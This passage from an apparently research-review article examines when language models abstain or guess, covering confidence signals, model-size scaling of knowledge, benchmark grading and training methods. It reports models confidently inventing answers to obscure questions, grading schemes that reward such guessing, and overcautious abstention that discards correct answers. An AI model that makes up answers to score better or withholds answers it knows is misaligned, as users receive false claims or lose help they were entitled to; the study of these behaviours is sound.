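| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% |

Accuracy was about the same in the two quarters of problems that the models rated easiest, and fell sharply only in the quarter they rated hardest. The overall correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185. The ratings identified many of the problems that were too hard for the models, but barely predicted accuracy on the rest.

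The study did not let the models abstain, but its figures can be used to estimate the effect of abstaining based on these ratings. The hardest-rated group contains 17% of all pairs of model and problem. If the models declined to answer those, accuracy would rise from 60% on all problems to about 65% on the ones they answered. Per hundred problems, they would avoid about 11 wrong answers and lose about 7 right ones. A single model's ratings may work somewhat better, because pooling mixes models that use the scale differently.

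The irrelevant passages lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points but did not raise the models' difficulty ratings. The average rating fell by 0.18 points, though this drop could be due to chance. Akimitsu also found that the passages lowered accuracy most on problems the models had rated as easy. A model that abstained based on its ratings would answer most of those problems.

### Confidence and unanswerable questions

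A model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right better than it predicts whether the question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested both predictions on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions per model. The unanswerable questions were often philosophical. Wagner trained simple classifiers to make each distinction from the model's output confidence.

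The classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but they separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. On average, the models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones they got wrong. A confidence threshold that rejects most unanswerable questions would therefore also reject many that the model could answer.

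Classifiers using the models' internal activity detected unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Much of this success came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier using only the words reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rested on a false assumption. The AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.78 for the internal classifiers, and to between 0.50 and 0.58 for output confidence, which is at or near chance.

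Wagner then told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model had never explicitly challenged one without this instruction, but now it challenged 74% of the false assumptions, along with 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions, so it did not distinguish between them. When Wagner gave Llama the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier flagged, it challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. The instruction alone made Llama challenge more questions of both kinds, and adding the classifier made it more selective.

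All five models were small, and stronger ones may be better at spotting false assumptions. But the results are another reason to keep unanswerable questions out of a graded test, since a model could order answerable questions well and still score poorly when unanswerable ones are mixed in.

### A boundary in the wrong place or questions in the wrong order

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the placement of a threshold from the ordering of cases. Let H be the share of questions a model declines among those it would get wrong, and F the share it declines among those it would get right. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out in a study of when models act, the two quantities are

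d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the same function as Φ⁻¹. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question. The criterion c measures its general tendency, and here a positive value means a bias toward answering. In the symmetric example, H is 80% and F is 20%, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0.

In Kumaran's experiment where models first answered and then decided whether to stand by the answer, GPT-4o withdrew 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. Gemma 4 withdrew 17% and 14%. Both were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ was 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Gemma). GPT-4o withdrew far too many right answers (c = −0.71), and Gemma kept most of its wrong ones (c = 1.02). The four reasoning models did only a little better, withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones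 on every test, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

When many right and wrong answers have similar confidence, a model that abstains to avoid errors also discards many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which confidence is well calibrated, yet reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining would mean discarding 52% of the correct answers.

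The loss from abstaining varies between models and does not depend only on how much they know. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four small models on trivia questions, the reduction ranged from 15% to 30%. The models with larger reductions gained more accuracy from declining to give their least confident answers.

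Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate model but had the least informative confidence. A version of Llama 3 8B without post-training was the least accurate and had the most informative confidence. An earlier version of the study reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and informative confidence. That relationship disappeared when Cacioli corrected the automatic grader, which had missed 53% of one model's right answers, mainly because they were part of longer sentences.

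Models differ even more in how readily they abstain than in how well they pick out the questions they are likely to get wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research findings, with an option to abstain. When the options included the right answer, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, three Claude models 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with another wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

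Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer was available. But without a run that forces the models to answer, we can't tell how many of those questions they would have answered correctly. Astra abstained most and was also the most accurate when it answered. The small effect of removing the right answer is also ambiguous, because a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect its absence.

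*AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. Models from different developers differed most clearly in the criterion (c), their bias toward acting or abstaining. Anthropic's models were near neutral, while Google's were biased toward acting. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, meaning the newer model was more willing to act, but d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, so it was hardly better at judging when it should act.

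We can roughly estimate how many points each fault loses from Pan and colleagues' SimpleQA results, if the Gaussian model is right and answers score +1 when right and −1 when wrong. GPT-4.1 gave about 34 right and 60 wrong answers per hundred questions, for a score of −26. Its Refusal Index implies that it would get about 35 right if forced to answer everything. With its current ordering, its best possible score is +1, which it would get by declining about 91 questions. With perfect ordering, it could score +35. GPT-4.1 therefore loses 27 points to the misplaced boundary and another 34 to poor ordering.

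Claude Sonnet 4 gave about 9 right and 6 wrong answers, for a score of +3, and would get about 26 right if forced to answer every question. Its boundary between answering and abstaining is close to the best position for this penalty, so nearly all of the 23-point gap between 3 and 26 is due to ordering. With a much lower penalty, it would be too cautious. GPT-4.1's boundary would be right if the penalty for a wrong answer were only about 0.23 points.

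Poor ordering is the more common fault in these tests, appearing in every model that Pan and Kumaran measured, even those with a sensible abstention rate. Tests made up mostly of hard questions may exaggerate it, though. Misplaced boundaries explain more of the difference between models, and changing the prompt can move them. Zhou's results show an extreme case of misplacement, in which GPT-4 kept answering far beyond the difficulty at which its accuracy fell. It abstained too rarely to show how well it could choose which questions to decline.

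## How model size moves the boundary

A larger model can store more rare facts, so its knowledge boundary should lie further out on any scale of obscurity. Under the scoring rule described earlier, the best place to stop answering is m + s ln λ, where m is the knowledge boundary. The answer boundary should therefore move out by the same distance if the slope and the penalty stay the same. In practice, knowledge grows regularly with model size, but the answer boundary moves with it in only some model families.

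### Limited storage and a long tail of facts

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated from experiments with invented facts that a language model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues later estimated 3.6 bits using another method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) builds on both estimates. Storing an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any year since 1500. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could hold at most about 220 million such years, and only if it stored nothing else, not even the institutions' names.

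Better training can do little about this limit. A model can use one procedure for every addition problem, but it can't infer the year a town in Maine was founded from other facts about the town, so it has to store that year separately.

Facts also differ widely in how often they appear in text. Under Zipf's law, a common description of such differences, the thousandth most frequent fact appears about a thousandth as often as the most frequent one. A model with ten times the storage can hold about ten times as many facts, so the rarest facts it holds are about ten times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship in experiments with small models, measuring an exponent of 1.15, which means that a tenfold larger model can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

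Every tenfold increase in model size should therefore add about the same number of correct answers on a test whose questions are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of rarity. The even spread of the questions explains this better than Li's argument for the same prediction, which is that the number of facts above a frequency cut-off grows only logarithmically as the cut-off falls. Zipf's law doesn't imply logarithmic growth.

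### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, nearly all for the easier tiers, because a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know. Another 557 come from Wikidata and 97 from manual work and earlier versions of the test. The remaining 345 ask for the research field of a named computer scientist, plus one paper, system, institution or co-author. These questions also invite the model to say so if it doesn't know the person.

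Six "landmark" models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six get wrong. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark answered them correctly and a larger one didn't, which often means that the question is ambiguous.

| Tier | Landmark that answers correctly | Example | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
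|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size not public) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 points |
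| 7 | None | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 2.2 points |

Li put the questions to 201 models from 27 developers, and another model graded the replies. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. Naming a researcher's field without supporting detail earns half a point. A model's overall score is its average over the seven tiers. Li did not run the questions again with abstention ruled out, so the score depends on both a model's knowledge and how often it abstains.

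### Sixteen points per tenfold increase

Li fitted a straight line to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N in billions of parameters, it is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀ N

The line predicts a score of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). When Li left out each model in turn and used the line to estimate its size from its score, half the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the model's actual size, and 86% were within a factor of 3.

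These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because Li first removed models that declined to answer abnormally often or that post-training had damaged. In a separate analysis of 100 open models with known release dates, size alone explained 81% of the variation.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Across 41 of these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per word (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). This fits the storage argument, since a fact can be stored in any of the experts.

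Within tier i, Li models accuracy as a logistic function of size:

T_i(N) = L_i / (1 + e^(−k_i (log N − m_i)))

L_i is the highest accuracy any model reaches in tier i, m_i is the log model size at which accuracy is half of L_i, and k_i is the steepness of the curve. Each curve shows the accuracy of many models on questions of one difficulty, as in item response theory. Harder tiers have midpoints at larger model sizes.

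This explains the uneven gains in the table of tiers. Nearly all the models answer tier 1 questions correctly, and few of the open ones can answer tier 6 questions, so extra size makes little difference in either tier. The midpoints of tiers 3 to 5 lie within the range of sizes that Li tested, and accuracy in those tiers climbs steeply with size. The seven gains average 15.9 points, which is the slope of the overall line.

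### Finding the tier a model has reached

A model's knowledge boundary is where its accuracy crosses 50%, if we take the ceiling as 100% and ignore lucky guesses. Google's Gemma 3 models are convenient for locating this boundary because the four in the table declined at most about 5% of the questions in any tier, so their results are close to what they would be if they had to answer every question.

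| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 81% | 48% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 79% | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 94% | 48% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98% | 98% | 64% | 36% | 15% |

The smallest model's boundary is just before tier 2, the 12-billion-parameter model's is just before tier 3, and the largest model's is halfway between tiers 3 and 4. The boundary moves about 1.6 tiers as size grows 27-fold, or roughly one tier per tenfold increase. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, got 64% right in tier 5 and 23% in tier 6, so its boundary is between those tiers, or further out if it declined questions it could have answered.

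### What the landmarks build into the result

The landmark models have artificially sharp boundaries because their successes define the tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 94% in tier 6 to 11% in tier 7, which was built only from questions it had missed. GPT-5.5, which had no role in sorting the questions, fell from 67% to 20%. The same pattern appears in the lower tiers. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 97% in tier 2 to 31% in tier 3, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, fell only from 96% to 51%.

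The straight line also comes partly from how the questions were sorted into tiers. The first five landmark models are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of size, so an average over their tiers has to rise fairly evenly with log size, at least for models that resemble them. Tests that did not use models to sort the questions therefore provide better evidence. Among ten open models with published SimpleQA scores, size explained 90% of the variation in scores. Kandpal and colleagues found a similarly straight line for rare facts within the BLOOM family.

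Scores on the hardest tier are a poor measure of knowledge at any model size. SmolLM2 360M, a tiny open model, scored 18% on it, nearly as high as GPT-5.5. Half of the tier's questions are about researchers, where a plausible guess at the field can earn half a point, and some others, such as which country a mountain is in, are fairly easy to guess. An accuracy curve for this tier would need a floor above zero to account for guessing.

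### An independent check and a revision

Li, the study's only author and the chief scientist of the AI company Pine AI, also used the line in reverse to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. The study's first version put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis with Li's code in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

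The original scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer. The paper stated that scores within a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This mainly helped small models that guess. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave about 15 right and 85 wrong answers per hundred questions in tier 5, so it would have scored −70 without the floor. Raising the small models' scores flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

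Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, mostly because two researchers had the same name. After they removed these questions and the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They presented this as a sign of how much the estimates depend on the scoring, not as the true size. Removing the floor also loosened the fit, lowering R² from 0.92 to 0.82.

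Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The results above come from the revised version, which drops the penalty, removes 89 questions and gives ranges instead of single numbers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Even that range may be too narrow, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi models are the only ones used to fit the line that have a trillion parameters or more.

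Dropping the penalty for wrong answers did not solve the problem. With no penalty, GPT-4.1's estimated size is 2.2 trillion parameters, about four times Claude Opus 4.7's 538 billion. With a penalty of 1 and the floor in place, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. GPT-4.1 almost always guesses and Claude Opus 4.7 often abstains, so the scoring rule largely determines which model appears more knowledgeable.

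### Do newer models of the same size know more?

Li found that release date made almost no difference after accounting for model size. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that there was no clear trend in the original data under any variation they tried. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have rapidly caught up with larger, older ones.

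Some single families are exceptions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), another knowledge test, found that a tenfold increase in size added 7.6 points in Alibaba's Qwen3 family but 14.8 in the newer Qwen3.5. Li's results also favor Qwen3.5. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scored 55%, while a Qwen3 model of similar size and design scored 45%. Part of the difference is that the newer model declined fewer questions, but in tier 4 it was right on 55% of all questions, while the older model was right on only about 41% of those it answered.

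*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that within model families, knowledge scores rose more consistently with parameter count than reasoning scores did.

### Equal knowledge, opposite habits

Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B are close in size and scored 40% and 39% on Li's test. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly in the three hardest tiers, Gemma made up an answer to about 96% and Llama to about 4%. These guess rates, like the others below that Li does not state directly, are calculated from the published results for each tier.

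*KGHaluBench* found a similar contrast with different questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of entities correctly, but Llama described 30% falsely and Gemma 59%. Llama declined far more often, so it might have described more entities correctly if it had attempted them.

Guess rates also change greatly between generations of models from the same developer. Li reports 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but 3% to 4% for the small GPT-5 models. Among OpenAI's main models, the rate fell from about 39% for GPT-5 to about 17% for GPT-5.1, then rose to about 59% for GPT-5.4 and about 91% for GPT-5.5.

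Li describes the guess rate as a signature of the developer, with an average of 11% for Anthropic's Claude models and a maximum of 28%. The results by tier vary more than that, implying rates of about 4% for Claude Opus 4, 36% for Opus 4.6, 9% for Opus 4.8 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developer is therefore a poor predictor of its next model's guess rate.

### Larger models within one family

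Comparing different-sized models from one family removes many of the differences between developers. The table gives Li's results for four families, with guess rates for tiers 5 to 7 combined. The shares of questions declined are approximate because they include a few half-points. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its GPT-5 models. The Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before responding.

| Model | Tier 4: correct | Tier 4: declined | Tier 5: correct | Tier 5: declined | Guess rate, tiers 5–7 |
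|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 2% | 6% | 4% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 62% | 3% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 34% | 22% | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25% | 13% | 9% | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29% | 14% | 4% | 52% | 41% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 9% | 8% | 37% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72% | 7% | 19% | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 41% | 48% | 5% | 89% | 5% |
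| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 30% | 25% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 2% | 80% | 15% | 39% |

The Llama models come closest to the expected pattern. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the point where correct answers drop below half and the answer boundary both move about one tier toward harder questions. In the Gemma family, knowledge grows with size, but no model has an answer boundary. Larger Qwen3 models are more knowledgeable, but how often they decline doesn't change steadily with size.

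The answer boundary moves further from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 than the larger model's knowledge seems to justify. GPT-5 mini stops getting most questions right and starts declining most of them at almost the same difficulty, between tiers 4 and 5. GPT-5 stops getting most questions right between tiers 5 and 6, but does not decline most of them until tier 7. In tier 6, it answered 44% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly.

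Abstention on questions about invented concepts varies just as irregularly with model size. Jung and Gonen asked five Qwen3 models about terms and names that do not exist. Averaged over their question types, the share of replies that failed to abstain fell from 21% for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 7% for the one with 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. Li's guess rates for Qwen3 also fall between 8 and 14 billion parameters and rise at 32 billion, so the reversal is probably a real difference between these models. In the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model failed to abstain in 22% of replies, compared with 8% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

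Two broader comparisons also yield no simple rule. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features added to the game *Minecraft* after the models were trained. The models could consult older pages of the game's wiki, so the test did not measure memory alone. Larger models answered ordinary questions about the game more accurately (rank correlation 0.60), but size had no significant relationship with admitting ignorance about the new features. On logic problems, Ling and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to choose "Unknown" when the problem had an answer.

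A model's size limits how many facts it can store, but not how often it abstains, which depends on how willing post-training has made it to answer. A small model can decline everything it does not know, and a large one can guess every time. Larger models also aren't reliably better at choosing which questions to decline. Pan and colleagues found no strong link between size and their Refusal Index, which measures this ability.

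### Why abstention makes a model look smaller

When a model abstains on a question it could have answered correctly, Li's test treats the fact as missing from the model. Scores rise by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, so each point lost this way lowers the estimated size by about 13%.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. Read literally, the line would make the newer model about 22 times smaller. In tier 5, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 15%. The older model was right on 77% of the tier's questions and wrong on 8%, so about nine in ten of its answers were correct, although Li describes it as bluffing. If Claude Sonnet 4 knew the same facts, declining more often prevented about 7 wrong answers and about 62 right ones per hundred questions.

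We can't tell whether it did know them without a run that forces it to answer. A comparison within one model is more convincing. Claude Opus 4.1 got 25% of tier 5 questions right when it answered immediately, and 71% when it reasoned in writing first. Its wrong answers rose only from 1% to 6%. The weights were the same both times, so the model must have had access to far more facts than it used in its immediate answers, though reasoning may have helped it recall some of them.

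DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose size is public, shows the effect. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but its size estimated from the line is 181 billion without written reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. The share of tier 5 questions it declined fell from about 64% without reasoning to 4% with it.

Such large effects are unusual. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without written reasoning, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average and improved it in 18 cases. The gain was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and vanished in tier 7, as one would expect if reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but cannot add any. The average includes losses as well as gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points because it declined about half of tier 5 with reasoning, compared with 15% without it.

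Reasoning can also lead a model to make a false claim instead of abstaining. When Thakur and colleagues withheld the wiki pages, reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to abstain on questions about the new *Minecraft* features, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none more likely to. In most of the lost abstentions, the model instead claimed that the feature did not exist.

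## How later training sets the willingness to answer

Post-training can change how confident a model must be before it answers, or it can make the model better at identifying the questions it would get wrong and declining those first. Comparing two methods that decline the same number of questions separates the two effects. If both start from the same knowledge, the one that gives more correct answers is better at choosing which questions to decline.

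### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is then zero, so the best confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ), is also zero. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. At least one answer has some chance of being right, so giving it has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero.

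Suppose two models both answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 20 of them right. The second model scores higher, 620 to 600, although it gave 380 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge rates replies from 1 to 10, and under its guidelines, an abstention may score lower than a helpful reply that contains false claims. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from adding hallucination tests while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

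Training experiments show the same incentive. In a preliminary phase of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning. Some copies only earned points for correct answers, while others also lost points for wrong ones. The researchers then scored all the copies with a penalty for errors, on a scale where always abstaining would earn zero. On trivia questions, the copies trained with a penalty averaged 0.03 and the others −0.13. On NQ-Open, the set of search-engine questions, the averages were −0.04 and −0.35. Guan's puzzle experiments had a similar result.

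These experiments show how a reward changes a model during training, but not how much public leaderboards have influenced commercial models. Guess rates among commercial models vary too much for a shared incentive to explain. In Li's test of obscure facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 models ranged from almost never guessing to guessing nearly every time, although the company faced much the same leaderboards with all of them.

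### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping existing benchmarks but adding the scoring rule to each question. A prompt might state that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Some school and university entrance exams have long stated their penalties like this. When the penalty is hidden, how cautious a model must be to score best depends on a penalty it hasn't been given. Stating the penalty allows a single model to do best under all of them by adjusting its threshold.

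Their 2026 paper tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. In the method, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows the results when no scoring rule was stated. The wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, normally | Correct, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
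|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Per hundred questions, the check withheld 3 to 13 correct answers and 10 to 32 wrong ones. About a third or less of the withheld answers were correct, so the check was selective. But the experiment didn't include a plain confidence threshold that declines the same number of questions, so it can't show whether agreement between answers ranks questions better than the model's own confidence does.

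The check lowered every model's accuracy. But when the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the check, because the prompt then told the models never to abstain, and the researchers instead asked each model to pick the better of its two answers. This raised scores by one or two points.

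Stating a penalty in test prompts may not change how a model behaves in ordinary conversation, where users rarely state one. The model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and go on guessing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. But they argue that models are now permanently in exam mode, and that a stated rule at least lets models distinguish an exam from other situations.

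The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the user and the question, since a wrong elevator weight limit matters more than a wrong acronym. Kalai and colleagues respond that even an arbitrary confidence threshold makes grading objective if the model is told the threshold. They also acknowledge that grading responses only as correct, wrong or abstaining is too coarse, because "sometime in autumn" is neither a full answer nor an abstention.

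Current models also respond poorly to stated penalties, as Wang's and Moon's experiments showed. For now, a benchmark that states penalties would partly measure whether a model can follow the rule at all. That may be useful, because developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The most direct training method is to find the questions a model fails and fine-tune it to answer them with "I don't know", while keeping the correct answers to the rest. Yang and colleagues compared such fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply, and with their own method, CASAL. CASAL measures the average difference in internal activity between questions the model can answer and questions it can't, then trains part of a single layer to make that difference larger.

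The cost shows up in how often the model declined questions it knew.

| Training | PopQA | TriviaQA | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| DPO | 22% | 14% | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| CASAL | 20% | 7% | 7% |

CASAL reduced answers to unknown questions by roughly 30% to 40%, but hardly changed how often the model declined known ones. Simply raising the threshold for answering would have increased abstention on both, so CASAL must have made the model better at separating known questions from unknown ones. With 640 training examples, it did at least as well on unknown questions as the other methods did with 12,800. Models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning declined noticeably more known questions on two of the three question sets.

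Besides making the model withhold answers, training lowered its accuracy on the PopQA questions it had known, from 91% to 83% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 85% after CASAL. This kind of training also works poorly against the errors described earlier that build on real associations.

Fine-tuning can also push a model toward guessing. If the example replies contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, they train it to give answers it cannot retrieve. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and then increased them. A short training run could therefore look harmless even if a longer one would increase hallucinations.

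### Reinforcement learning against a filter

Reinforcement learning can give separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. The main experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared this approach with filtering the answers of an unmodified model. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each, using prompts that stated a threshold of 60%, 75% or 90%. They tested it on 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open at 65% and 85%, thresholds not used in training.

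The filter prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". A formula fitted to 500 other trivia questions converts the result into a calibrated probability that the answer is right, and the filter shows the answer only if that probability is above the threshold. A more elaborate version, the learned selector, first fine-tunes a copy of the model to recognize correct answers, using 8,000 of the model's answers labeled right or wrong.

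The table averages both thresholds. The reinforcement learning row shows the variant with the best scores.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: error rate when answering | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Filter without calibration | 71% | 36% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Calibrated filter | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
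| Reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Calibrating the filter only shifted the threshold. It left the order of the answers unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.779 before and after. It removed about 21 wrong answers and 30 correct ones per hundred trivia questions. The score still rose because wrong answers are penalized heavily at these thresholds.

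The learned selector ranked answers better, raising the AUROC to 0.852. At the 65% threshold, the calibrated filter and the selector both answered about 40% of the trivia questions, but 23% of the filter's answers were wrong, compared with 16% of the selector's. At 85%, the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 21% of the questions.

On NQ-Open, the selector again ranked answers better than the filter (0.787 against 0.648), yet it scored worse than a model that never answers. Its calibration came from trivia questions and was too optimistic for NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, no more than 35% of its answers should have been wrong, but 46% were.

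Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious. Per hundred trivia questions, the variant in the table gave about 28 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer correct ones than the original model. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers could not establish a benefit from any of the three design changes they tested. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points, and the drop was about the same in a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

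One possible reason is that the training compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards equally, and the comparison stays the same. The model learns about the penalty for errors only when some replies abstain. Guan's method of adding artificial admissions of failure is one way to supply such replies.

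The runs were short, with 504 questions each, so they don't rule out teaching selective abstention through reinforcement learning. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites reported gains from TruthRL, an earlier method with separate rewards for the three outcomes, which used different data and a different way of checking answers. The researchers also reviewed 150 replies and found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong, though correcting these barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia.

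### Training on stated confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence and leave the decision to a separate rule. A common way to score such reports is the Brier score, (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c equals p. A model trained to minimize this penalty therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right. SaySelf, another method that the study describes, trains the answering model on written reflections about its own uncertainty and then uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence it states.

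This kind of training doesn't withhold any correct answers by itself, because nobody has set a threshold yet. A better Brier score doesn't prove that answers are ranked better. Calibrating the filter for Qwen3-14B improved the score on trivia from 0.314 to 0.189 without changing the ranking. The selector reached 0.154, and its higher AUROC shows that part of its improvement came from better ranking.

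### Prompts that announce the scoring

Without any training, a prompt can change how often a model abstains. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a confidence rating, states the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4, so the model should answer if it is more than 70% sure. After each abstention, a second prompt asks for a best guess.

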